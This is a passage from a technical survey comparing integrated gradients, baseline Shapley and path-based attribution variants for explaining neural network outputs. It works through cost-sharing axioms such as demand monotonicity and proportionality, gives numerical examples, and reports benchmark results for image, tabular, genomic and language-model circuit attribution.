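The Shapley value has the same problem if it is applied one layer at a time, as in a method called Deep SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of x₁x₂x₃ with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1). The results depend on which multiplication the network does first:

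| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃, layer by layer | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x₁(x₂x₃), layer by layer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Baseline Shapley on the whole function | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Integrated gradients on the whole function | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the first row, the last multiplication combines x₃ with the product x₁x₂. Each receives 1/2, and x₁ and x₂ split the product's half equally. Both layer-by-layer results also break symmetry preservation, because the three features are interchangeable but receive unequal attributions.

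Integrated gradients would give the same uneven results if applied separately to each multiplication, so the unevenness comes from working layer by layer. Implementation invariance is therefore an argument against DeepLIFT, LRP and Deep SHAP, but not against baseline Shapley. Even against LRP, the argument may not be decisive in practice. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP to find the parts of a language model that matter for a task, and reports results about as faithful as those of integrated gradients with less computation.

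### Equal credit for equal units

Proportionality distinguishes integrated gradients from baseline Shapley. Suppose a model depends only on an applicant's total income, with F = (x₁ + x₂)³, where x₁ is salary and x₂ is rental income. With baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), the output rises from 0 to 216. Along the straight path (5t, t), both partial derivatives equal 3(6t)² = 108t², which averages 36 as t goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients therefore attributes 5 × 36 = 180 to salary and 1 × 36 = 36 to rental income.

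Under baseline Shapley, the salary adds 125 if it comes first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it comes second, for an average of 170. The rent adds 1 if it comes first and 216 − 125 = 91 if it comes second, for an average of 46. Each unit of salary is therefore attributed 34 and each unit of rent 46, although a unit of either has the same effect in the model.

The difference arises because baseline Shapley adds the salary as a single block. If income rises one unit at a time, the six units add 1, 7, 19, 37, 61 and 91, which average 36. The unit of rent could come at any of the six positions, but baseline Shapley averages only the first and the last, which gives (1 + 91)/2 = 46. Although Sundararajan and Najmi propose baseline Shapley in the same paper, they call the results of integrated gradients in this example "a bit more principled".

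The argument also covers weighted sums, which are more common in machine learning. Logistic regression, for example, computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and converts the result to a probability with an S-shaped curve. At each point on the straight line, the slope of the curve scales every feature's contribution by the same factor, so integrated gradients gives shares in proportion to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With a baseline of zeros, this is the product of coefficient and feature value that people already inspect in linear models. Baseline Shapley generally gives different proportions because of the curve.

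Proportionality is most convincing when features consist of interchangeable units, as income does. It is less convincing for a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an applicant has a degree, because the feature has no intermediate values.

### Computing cost and dimmed pictures

If every pixel is a feature, a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders, a number with more than 35,000 digits. Many orders share intermediate pictures, but calculating baseline Shapley exactly still requires the network's output for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of pixels. Users can sample orders at random instead, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that a single order takes as many runs of the network as there are features, here 10,000.

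Integrated gradients usually needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, because each one returns the derivatives for all features at once. Some networks need more, and Sundararajan and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. The advantage over baseline Shapley is smaller when there are few features. With ten features, baseline Shapley needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outputs, which most computers can calculate quickly.

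The two methods also run the network on different intermediate inputs. With a black baseline, every point on the straight line is the original picture at lower brightness. Baseline Shapley instead uses pictures with some pixels black and the others unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that these pictures could be very different from the training data, and that the attributions would be worse as a result.

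But dimmed pictures can be unfamiliar to a network too. If it was trained on daylight photographs, its training data may not include any at a tenth of their normal brightness, and the black baseline is hardly a typical photograph. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, the developers of Expected Gradients made this criticism of black and white baselines and proposed using training images instead. That makes both ends of the path realistic, but the midpoint is still unrealistic because it shows two photographs superimposed.

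The problem is more serious for text. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, and halving those numbers usually produces a list that matches no token. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline of zeros is not a valid input for a text network. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so a word with no importance would, in the limit, be all zeros.

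*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested attribution methods on six language models and two collections of text. It replaced the tokens each method ranked as most important with zeros and measured how much less likely the correct next token became under the model. In six of the 12 combinations, a single gradient multiplied by the input did clearly better than integrated gradients with 20 points. Integrated gradients did clearly better in one, and the two were within 0.01 of each other in the other five. These results suggest that the straight path brings little benefit when attributing language models' outputs to tokens. However, 20 points may have been too few, and replacing tokens with zeros gives the model unfamiliar inputs.

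The claim that the straight path stays closer to realistic inputs is plausible for pictures with a black baseline, but it doesn't hold for all data.

### Neurons inside the network

Researchers also want to know which internal neurons contributed to an output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to this question. They split each partial derivative of F by the chain rule into the parts that pass through each neuron of a layer. A neuron's conductance is the total attribution that passes through it:

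Cond(y) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dt

Here y is the neuron's output, and the sum runs over the input features. If every route from the inputs to the network's output passes through the layer, the conductances of the layer's neurons add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the formula. The sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ over all features is the rate dy/dt at which the neuron's activation changes along the path, so

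Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dt) dt

This is a path method whose features are the neurons. As the input moves along the straight line, the layer's activations also trace a path, usually a curved one. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) uses the same idea to define integrated gradients for a hidden layer. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the path through the layer need not be monotone, since a neuron's activation may rise and then fall.

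A path that is straight at the inputs is generally not straight inside the network, so users have to choose where it should be straight. Suppose a network computes x₁²x₂ using two neurons, a = x₁² and b = x₂, whose product is the output. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the activations follow the curve (4t², 3t). The conductance of a is the integral of 3t × 8t, which is 8, and the conductance of b is the integral of 4t² × 3, which is 4. These match the attributions of x₁ and x₂. A straight line through the hidden layer, from (0, 0) to (4, 3), would give each neuron 6.

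Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on a network that recognises objects in photographs. Its layers consist of filters, groups of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the picture. On 100 photographs, removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of thousands, was enough to change the network's answer. When the researchers removed one filter at a time, the drop in score had a correlation of 0.79 with the filter's conductance. It had a higher correlation, 0.92, with the filter's activation times its gradient, but they argue that removing filters one at a time favours this simpler measure.

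They also used each measure to choose a few filters, then trained a classifier on those filters to tell five kinds of object apart. With five filters chosen by conductance, the classifiers were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for five chosen by activation times gradient.

Lundstrom and colleagues used a related calculation to find the neurons responsible for the attribution to one part of a picture. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they removed the 1 per cent of neurons in one layer that were most responsible for the attribution to the light on the right. The network's confidence in its answer stayed the same, but most of the attribution moved to the light on the left.

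Other results are less favourable. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared methods on a network that reads handwritten digits. They reset some of its neurons to their baseline activations and checked how well the attributions predicted the change in the output. DeepLIFT's errors were 8 per cent smaller than those of conductance in one layer and 43 per cent smaller in another, and it took 15 seconds, while conductance took more than 500. Multiplying a single gradient by the change in activation did about as well as conductance. They still recommend conductance to users who want implementation invariance. But internal neurons are themselves part of the implementation, so when a method attributes to them, that axiom can only apply to the rest of the network.

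In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used integrated gradients along a path that is straight in the hidden layer to measure how strongly the features of one layer influence those of the next. They chose this method partly because it is consistent under changes of coordinates. The state of a layer is a list of activations, but researchers can describe the same state in other coordinates, and it is often unclear which description is best.

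Suppose two neurons, z₁ and z₂, both go from 0 to 1. Their average, u = (z₁ + z₂)/2, and half their difference, v = (z₁ − z₂)/2, describe the same states. Since v is 0 at both ends, it seems wrong to give it any credit. On the straight line v stays at 0, so it gets no credit, whatever the rest of the network computes. The walks along the edges change one neuron before the other, so v leaves 0 and comes back. If the output is z₁²z₂, the average over the two edge walks gives v 1/12 of the total. Baseline Shapley can avoid this by switching u and v on and off instead of the neurons, but then its path depends on whether the states are described by z₁ and z₂ or by u and v.

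This argument also counts against conductance, whose path through the layer is generally curved. The argument is weaker if individual neurons are the right units, and most networks treat them specially by applying a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately.

In experiments by Bushnaq and colleagues, graphs of these influences helped reveal the structure of two small networks, one for modular addition and one for classifying images, but were of little use for language models. The researchers suspect that the features of language models don't fit the kind of coordinates they used, so this failure is weak evidence against integrated gradients itself.

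Integrated gradients has been more successful in finding circuits, which are small parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. Edge attribution patching is a fast method that multiplies the change in a component's activation by a single gradient to estimate the effect of replacing that activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unreliable where the gradient is close to zero, as it was for 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A variant, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient along the straight line between two inputs. Unlike conductance, it multiplies this average by the total change in activation, so the results need not add up to the change in the output. For the neurons a and b above, it would give 6 and 4 instead of 8 and 4.

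*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) used both versions to study anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it. EAP-IG found more faithful circuits in seven of eight comparisons. But methods trained for the task can do better. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking of a model's components so that the top-ranked ones preserve its behaviour on their own. On a standard circuit-finding benchmark, their method significantly outperformed every method they compared it with, including integrated gradients.

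## The case for averaging over orderings

Baseline Shapley, which economists call the Shapley–Shubik rule when the baseline is zero, does not depend on how the model behaves between each feature's baseline value and its actual value. Its supporters consider this an advantage for many models and questions.

### Switching features on and off

Calculating baseline Shapley only requires being able to run the model. This matters most for tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees. Suppose a tree returns 1 (approve the loan) if income is at least 30 and savings are at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (20, 5) and the applicant has (50, 12), so the output rises from 0 to 1. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist, so the formula for integrated gradients gives both features zero. Baseline Shapley gives the whole 1 to whichever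 feature switches second in each ordering, so each feature gets 1/2 on average.

For some features, presence or absence is also what the user wants to know about. A doctor might ask how much a previous heart attack adds to a patient's predicted risk. The natural comparison is with the same patient without the heart attack, and no patient can have 0.4 of a heart attack. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, note that people often assign responsibility by such comparisons. For example, the claim that smoking causes cancer presumes that the risk would be lower without smoking if everything else stayed the same. They interpret every path method as a series of these comparisons, but a smooth path requires infinitely many, each infinitely small. Baseline Shapley needs only finitely many, each between two inputs that a user can write down.

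Baseline Shapley uses only two values per feature, so its attributions also don't depend on the scale on which a feature is measured. For x₁²x₂ at (2, 3) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 8 to the first feature and 4 to the second, but 6 to each if the model takes x₁² as its input instead of x₁. Baseline Shapley attributes 6 to each in both cases.

The same holds if an analyst replaces income with its logarithm, or makes any other change of scale that keeps the values in order. Economists call this property ordinality. It is stronger than affine scale invariance, which covers only changes like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Simple random order methods to share costs* (2003) shows that, among additive rules with the dummy axiom, only averages over orderings have this property. The weights on the orderings may depend on which users have any demand. Integrated gradients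 is instead consistent under linear changes that mix features, such as describing two neurons by their average and half their difference.

### Demand monotonicity

The main argument for baseline Shapley is that it satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the function is non-decreasing in a feature, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients lacks this property. Let F = min(x₁, x₂) be the number of bicycles a workshop can build from x₁ frames and x₂ pairs of wheels, with baseline (0, 0).

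| Frames and pairs of wheels | Bicycles | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (4, 3) | 3 | 0 and 3 | 3/2 and 3/2 |

In the first row, the straight path is (t, 3t). Frames are always the smaller number, so they receive all the credit. In the second row, the path is (4t, 3t), so wheels are the smaller number and receive all the credit. Adding three frames raises output from 1 to 3 but lowers the attribution to frames from 1 to 0. Baseline Shapley gives each part half of the total because neither produces anything without the other, so the frames' share rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

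This function has a kink, but smooth models can have the same problem. Suppose a logistic regression predicts the probability that an applicant will repay a loan as 1/(1 + e^−(x₁ − x₂)), where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt. At the baseline (0, 0), the probability is 0.5. If debt is 3, increasing income from 5 to 8 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.99. But the integrated gradients attribution to income falls from 0.95 to 0.79, because more of the longer path lies where the probability is close to 1 and hardly rises. The baseline Shapley attribution rises from 0.66 to 0.72.

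Baseline Shapley has the property because raising xᵢ can't lower feature i's marginal contribution in any ordering. That contribution is the output after the feature switches from its baseline value to xᵢ, minus the output before. Raising xᵢ doesn't affect the output before the switch, and it can't lower the output after, because F is non-decreasing in xᵢ. The average over orderings therefore can't fall either. On the straight path, however, raising xᵢ moves every intermediate point, and the slopes at the new points may be lower.

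*Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) applies demand monotonicity to credit scoring. If a customer misses one more payment and the predicted risk rises, the attribution to missed payments should rise too, because the missed payment caused the change. A customer who saw it fall might conclude that missing payments had become less harmful. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that violating the axiom can lead people to believe that a monotone model is not monotone. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a study of financial models, prefers baseline Shapley to other versions of the Shapley value because baseline Shapley preserves axioms better.

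A cost-sharing rule without demand monotonicity also distorts incentives, because it lets some users reduce their bills by ordering more. Sun and Sundararajan suggest that a firm could use attributions to set bonuses for its departments. If the firm used integrated gradients, a department could lose its bonus by contributing more.

Integrated gradients can be defended on the grounds that it correctly credits the limiting factor. With four frames and three pairs of wheels, another pair of wheels would add a bicycle and another frame would add nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi find this reading reasonable, and don't think it is clear which method handles the minimum better. But the attribution is supposed to explain how the output rose from 0 to 3, and no bicycle would exist without frames. The gradient at the input, which is 0 for frames and 1 for pairs of wheels, already shows what is in short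 supply. The credit also switches abruptly, since frames receive nearly 3 when there are slightly fewer than three of them and nothing when there are slightly more.

How often this problem arises depends on the model. Sun and Sundararajan report an observation by Redekop that the Aumann–Shapley rule is demand monotonic when marginal costs are increasing. This means each further unit of a feature adds at least as much as the last, as with (x₁ + x₂)³. In both failures above, further units eventually add less. The same is true of many models that predict probabilities, so the problem is unlikely to be rare.

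### Four axioms and three methods

Demand monotonicity conflicts with other attractive axioms. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, worked out exactly which ones for cost-sharing rules that satisfy additivity and the dummy axiom. They considered four further axioms:

- *Scale invariance*: the shares don't depend on the units in which each good is measured.
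- *Demand monotonicity*, as above.
- *Upper bound for homogeneous goods*: if the cost depends only on the total quantity, no user pays more than the whole cost would be if every user demanded as much as this one.
- *Average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods*: the cost-sharing form of proportionality, under which every unit has the same price.

The upper bound limits how much large users can raise a small user's charge. Suppose the cost is the square of the total quantity, and three users demand 1, 2 and 10 units. The total cost is 13² = 169, or 13 per unit, so average-cost pricing charges the smallest user 13. If all three users demanded one unit each, the whole cost would be 3² = 9. The smallest user therefore pays more than the bound allows, because another user demands 10 units. Baseline Shapley also charges the smallest user 13.

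*Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) had proposed a rule that avoids this. The user with the smallest demand pays an equal share of the cost of giving everyone that amount, which is 9/3 = 3. The second user pays the same 3, plus half the extra cost of raising both remaining users to 2 units. This brings the total quantity to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and adds 25 − 9 = 16 to the cost, so the second user pays 3 + 8 = 11. The largest user pays 11 plus the remaining 169 − 25 = 144, or 155. If the largest user's demand fell from 10 units to 4, the other two would still pay 3 and 11. As a path method, serial cost sharing raises all quantities from zero at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches the user's demand.

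Friedman and Moulin proved that three pairs of axioms each characterise one kind of rule:

| Axioms, with additivity and dummy | Rules that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance and demand monotonicity | Averages over orderings, including Shapley–Shubik |
| Demand monotonicity and the upper bound | Serial cost sharing |
| Scale invariance and average-cost pricing | Aumann–Shapley |

No other combination is possible. In the three-user example, average-cost pricing violates the upper bound. The other conflicts are easiest to see with two goods, if we use the fact that every additive cost-sharing rule satisfying the dummy axiom is an average of path methods.

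The upper bound conflicts with scale invariance because it requires the path to complete the smaller demand early, before the total gets much larger. A scale-invariant rule uses the same paths, stretched to fit, whichever demand is smaller, so those paths would have to complete each good before the other, which is impossible.

Demand monotonicity conflicts with average-cost pricing. Suppose a cost of 1 arises only when x₁ has reached a level a and x₂ has reached a level b. On any path, the whole cost is charged to the good that reaches its level last. Average-cost pricing requires that, when the demand for x₁ rises, x₁ makes up a larger part of each intermediate total. x₁ therefore tends to reach its level sooner, so the cost is charged to x₂ more often. For some choice of a and b, the share of x₁ must fall although its demand has risen.

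Any three of the four axioms include one of these conflicting pairs, so an additive rule that obeys the dummy axiom can satisfy at most two of the four. Choosing between baseline Shapley and integrated gradients therefore means choosing between axioms.

*Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) matches each rule to a way of rationing a scarce good. Suppose two people claim 5 units and 1 unit, but only 2 units are available. Proportional rationing, which corresponds to Aumann–Shapley, gives them 5/3 and 1/3. Uniform rationing, which corresponds to serial cost sharing, divides the units equally unless someone claims less than an equal share, so each person receives 1. Under random priority, which corresponds to Shapley–Shubik, the two people queue in a random order and the first takes up to their full claim, so they receive either 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, depending on who is first.

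For most models, scale invariance is the hardest of the four axioms to give up. Sun and Sundararajan find it especially compelling in attribution because the variables may measure entirely different things. Serial cost sharing would raise income and age at the same speed, so the result would depend on whether income was in dollars or thousands of dollars. If we keep scale invariance, we must choose between demand monotonicity and proportionality.

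Proportionality applies only to models that depend on the sum of their features, and in the cube example it favours integrated gradients. Sun and Sundararajan cite Friedman and Moulin's own objection that such an axiom is not very natural, because it covers only part of the problem. Demand monotonicity applies whenever the output is non-decreasing in a feature, however the features combine. It therefore seems more useful for tabular data, where features rarely share a unit. The case for proportionality is stronger for images, where all pixels share a unit, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) calls it desirable in computer vision.

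Demand monotonicity is limited, however, because it concerns only one feature at a time. Suppose a model approves a couple's loan if their two incomes total at least 2 and they have a bank account. With incomes of 1 and 1, all three features are necessary, so baseline Shapley gives each 1/3. With incomes of 2 and 2, the account and either income are enough, so the account gets 2/3 and each income only 1/6. Doubling both incomes has halved both of their attributions. Sprumont (2010), in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*, rules out such cases with the axiom that when a group of users raise their demands, not all of them should pay less. Serial cost sharing satisfies this axiom but the Aumann–Shapley rule does not, so this weakness of baseline Shapley is no reason to prefer integrated gradients.

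### The axioms for baseline Shapley

Many rules satisfy scale invariance and demand monotonicity, since an average over orderings can give some orderings more weight than others, or even use a single ordering. Friedman and Moulin's theorem, as Sun and Sundararajan state it, singles out Shapley–Shubik by also requiring that relabelling the users does not change their shares. It also has a technical condition that shares change continuously when a demand is close to zero.

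Sundararajan and Najmi applied this result to models. They state that baseline Shapley is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity, symmetry preservation and some minor technical conditions. The theorem they rely on also assumes completeness. Their result depends on reducing attribution to cost sharing, and their reduction has a gap.

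The threshold function from the previous argument shows how these axioms lead to paths along the edges of the box. Suppose a method always uses the same path, stretched to fit the input, and the output becomes 1 once x₁ has reached a and x₂ has reached b. The feature that reaches its level last gets the credit. Doubling the input value of x₁ halves the fraction of its range that x₁ must cover to reach a. Feature 1 may then reach its level before feature 2 and get no credit, which demand monotonicity forbids. To prevent this, the features must reach their levels in the same order for every a and b. That requires one feature to complete its change before the other starts, so the path must follow the edges. Symmetry preservation then gives the two orderings equal weight.

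### The cost of many orderings

For tree ensembles, the dummy and linearity axioms make it possible to avoid computing the 2ⁿ model outputs that an exact calculation can require. A decision tree is a sum with one term for each leaf, or end point. The term equals the leaf's value if the input meets every condition on the way to that leaf, and zero otherwise. In a tree at most six splits deep, each term depends on at most six features. By dummy, all other features receive zero from that term, so 2⁶ = 64 combinations are enough. By linearity, a feature's total is the sum of its results across all terms. An ensemble of 500 such trees has at most 32,000 leaves and needs about two million small calculations, whether the data have 20 features or 2,000.

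For other models, users can sample random orderings. With 50 features, 1,000 orderings take about 50,000 runs of the model, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for the exact calculation. If a feature's marginal contributions all lie within a range of width R, the standard error of their average over 1,000 orderings is at most 0.016R, however many features there are. The contributions in each ordering add up to F(x) − F(x′), so completeness holds exactly even for a small sample. Demand monotonicity also holds exactly if the user applies the same sample of orderings to both inputs.

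Pictures still take a lot of computation. With 10,000 pixels, 1,000 orderings take 10 million runs. Switching 100 patches instead of single pixels reduces this to 100,000 runs, but the result no longer distinguishes pixels within a patch. The objection about computation is therefore strong for pictures but weak for most data in tables.

### Hybrid inputs

Baseline Shapley runs the model on hybrid inputs, which combine actual values with baseline values. A hybrid might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data contain no such person, so training doesn't ensure that the model's output for this hybrid is sensible, yet that output affects the attributions. For pictures, Sundararajan and Najmi accept that hybrids are likely to be less realistic than dimmed copies of the original.

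Averaging over orderings often compares more favourably on tabular data. Each value in a hybrid comes from the input or the baseline, so only the combination can be unrealistic. The straight path also produces values that no real example could have, such as a count of 0.4 heart attacks. A user can avoid the worst combinations by switching related features together, such as age and work experience, but the pair then receives a single attribution.

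In its original form, SHAP avoids hybrids by averaging over examples in the data that share the known feature values. But Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can violate the dummy axiom. Suppose the model is x₂² and nearly all examples are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. The input is a rare example, (5, 5), with an output of 25. Learning either feature's value is enough to identify this example and raise the average to 25. Each feature therefore receives about 11.25, although the model doesn't use x₁. Baseline Shapley gives x₁ zero for any baseline.

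They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten features. The averages over the data gave the seven unused features non-zero attributions, while baseline Shapley gave them zero.

Demand monotonicity can fail too. In another of their examples, the model is 100x₁ + x₂ and the data consist of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common. When x₁ = 1, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 increases the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the attribution to x₂ from about 16 to about −8. This happens because x₂ = 0 occurs in these data only when x₁ = 1, so it is a sign of a high output.

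Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that such methods need to suit the purpose of the explanation as well as have good mathematical properties. Averages over the data may suit someone who wants to know which features carry information about the output. But an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature needs to know how the output changes when only that feature changes, which requires running the model on hybrid inputs.

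## The case for choosing the path to suit the problem

Every path method whose path doesn't depend on the model satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, so these axioms don't determine which path to use. Many researchers choose one that reflects what they know about the data, for example that pictures contain both large shapes and fine details, or that one gene regulates another.

Much of this work responds to two complaints about integrated gradients, both described by Lundstrom and colleagues. The first is that attribution maps for pictures often look speckled, which researchers generally blame on sharp fluctuations in the gradient. The second is that with a black baseline, every black pixel receives zero attribution because it doesn't change along the path, even if it belongs to the object being classified, such as a blackbird.

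### From coarse to fine

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), which Sundararajan co-wrote, introduced Blur IG. Its path starts from a copy of the picture so blurred that it contains no useful information, and ends at the sharp picture. Let z(α) be the picture after a blur of strength α, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Pixel i then receives

∫ ∂F/∂zᵢ (z(α)) × (dzᵢ/dα) dα

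with α running from its maximum down to 0. A black pixel can now receive credit, because it starts out lighter if its surroundings are lighter.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also adds detail gradually, but keeps the black baseline. It treats the difference between picture and baseline as a grid of numbers and splits it into simple patterns, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

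x − x′ = σ₁P₁ + σ₂P₂ + …

Each pattern Pₖ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and the strengths σₖ run from largest to smallest. The first k terms are the closest approximation to the difference that any k such patterns can give. In photographs, the strong patterns tend to capture broad shapes and the weak ones texture and noise. Spectral IG therefore brings in the strong patterns first:

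γ(t) = x′ + φ₁(t)σ₁P₁ + φ₂(t)σ₂P₂ + …

Here φₖ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a duration ω, starting at time (1 − ω)(1 − σₖ/σ₁). With ω = 1, all patterns rise together, which gives the straight line. With ω close to 0, they rise almost one at a time. The researchers use ω = 0.4.

Spectral IG was tested on three sets of photographs and three networks. Each test restored pixels in order of attribution, removed them in the same order, and compared the network's confidence in the two cases. Spectral IG had the best score in seven of the nine combinations of photographs and network. For one network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.31 for Blur IG and 0.16 for integrated gradients. It took only 16 per cent longer than integrated gradients. But in a pilot study on text, it approached integrated gradients only when ω was large, so the order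 of the patterns seems to help mainly with pictures.

Both paths depend on the picture but not on the model, so completeness, linearity and dummy still hold. The Spectral IG paper states that the method keeps all the guarantees of integrated gradients, including symmetry. But its symmetry theorem is about rotating or reflecting the whole picture, and symmetry preservation can fail.

For example, suppose a picture has four pixels, with the bottom-left one black (0) and the others white (1). The baseline is all black, and the model multiplies the two top pixels. These pixels are interchangeable and have the same values, so the straight-line path gives each 1/2. As ω approaches 0, Spectral IG's attributions approach 0.72 for the left pixel and 0.28 for the right. The first pattern moves the two pixels from (0, 0) to (0.72, 1.17), and the second moves them to (1, 1). The right pixel rises above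 1 and then falls back, so the path isn't monotone, and non-decreasing positivity can also fail.

Blur IG has the same two weaknesses. A dark pixel inside a bright ring on a dark background brightens and then darkens again as the blur decreases. Pixels with the same start and end values can also differ in between, because their surroundings differ.

### Following causes

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge of which features influence which others. Suppose a network predicts the state of a cell from the activity of a gene, x₂. Another gene, x₁, produces a transcription factor, a protein that switches x₂ on. If the network ignores x₁, integrated gradients assigns x₁ zero attribution, although a biologist may be looking for this kind of upstream cause.

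Causal IG evaluates the model at the same points on the straight line, but divides the credit differently. A second model, trained on the data, predicts each feature from its direct causes. Suppose x₁ rises from 0 to 1, x₂ rises from 0 to 3, and the second model predicts that x₂ equals 2x₁. Then x₁ accounts for 2 of the 3 units by which x₂ rises. For the network F = x₂, integrated gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, while Causal IG gives them 2 and 1. In general, feature i receives

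Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ × rᵢ(t) dt + Σ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ × ∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ × (dxᵢ/dt) dt

In the first term, rᵢ(t) is the rate of change of the part of xᵢ that its causes don't explain. The sum covers every feature j that i directly influences, and sⱼ is the second model's prediction of that feature.

The method still satisfies completeness, and it satisfies linearity if the causal graph and the second model stay the same. It preserves symmetry only for features with the same causes, effects and mechanism. It violates the dummy axiom by design, since it gives x₁ credit in a network that ignores x₁. Michiels and colleagues describe the method as true to the data rather than to the model, and don't intend it for finding faults in a model.

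In simulated data with known causal effects, Causal IG ranked the features that have no causes of their own almost perfectly, and integrated gradients did considerably worse. A causal version of the Shapley value did nearly as well as Causal IG, but took hours instead of minutes. But the researchers gave both causal methods the true equations behind the data.

They also trained a network to recognise cells exposed to interferon-β, which triggers defences against viruses. The data covered 6,941 genes, and the causal graph came from a database of known interactions. Causal IG ranked the responding transcription factors higher than integrated gradients did. Integrated gradients was better at ranking the genes whose own activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells. When the researchers removed or reversed links in the graph, Causal IG became less accurate, but adding false links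 had almost no effect.

### Many baselines

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced expected gradients, the average of integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. In practice, each sample uses a random baseline and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input.

The paper states that expected gradients satisfies the same axioms as integrated gradients. Lundstrom and colleagues later worked out how the axioms apply to a distribution of baselines. Linearity and dummy carry over unchanged, but the attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Symmetry preservation requires that swapping the two features leaves the distribution of baselines the same. For example, if the function is x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely, the attributions are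 1/2 and 1/2 for the first baseline and 0 and 1 for the second, so expected gradients gives 1/4 and 3/4.

Reveal-IG, the method proposed in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, goes further and makes every point on the path a distribution of inputs. For pictures, each pixel follows a normal distribution. Its mean μᵢ moves from 0 to the pixel's actual value, and its standard deviation σᵢ shrinks from 1 to 0.25, so the picture gradually emerges from noise. If G is the model's average output under these distributions, pixel i receives

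aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ ∂G/∂μᵢ × (dμᵢ/dt) + ∂G/∂σᵢ × (dσᵢ/dt) ] dt

Completeness holds for G but not for F. For F = x² at x = 2, the average output G rises from 0² + 1² = 1 to 2² + 0.25² = 4.06, so the attribution is 3.06, although F rises by 4 between 0 and 2. The method still satisfies linearity and dummy, because the pixels vary independently and the path doesn't depend on the model. Linearity fails in one variant, which sets the final standard deviation by testing how much noise the model tolerates.

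The aim is to make attributions less dependent on what the model does far from the input. The researchers placed a bump on an otherwise flat function of two features, moved it in a circle around the baseline, and recorded the attribution at (1, 1). The integrated gradients attribution changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to (1, 1), even though the bump was far from that point. Reveal-IG showed the same effect more weakly.

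On 1,000 photographs, the researchers restored and removed pixels in order of positive attribution. Reveal-IG scored 0.23 on one network, compared with 0.10 for the next best method and 0.08 for integrated gradients. They also tested how well the total attribution of a random set of pixels predicts the change in output when those pixels are removed. Reveal-IG again did best, but scored only 0.08, where 1 would be perfect. Reveal-IG took about seven times as long as integrated gradients for pictures, and up to 1,000 times as long for data in tables. For tables, it shifts probability between values found in the data, so it doesn't need the model's gradients and also works for decision trees.

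### Letting the model choose the path

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduced Guided IG, which at each step moves only the pixels with the smallest partial derivatives, until every pixel has reached its value in the input. This keeps the path away from steep regions, which its developers think cause the noise. For a picture with n pixels, the path can be up to √n times as long as the straight line, or up to 100 times as long if there are 10,000 pixels. A computer also has to calculate the steps in sequence, because each depends on the gradients at the one before.

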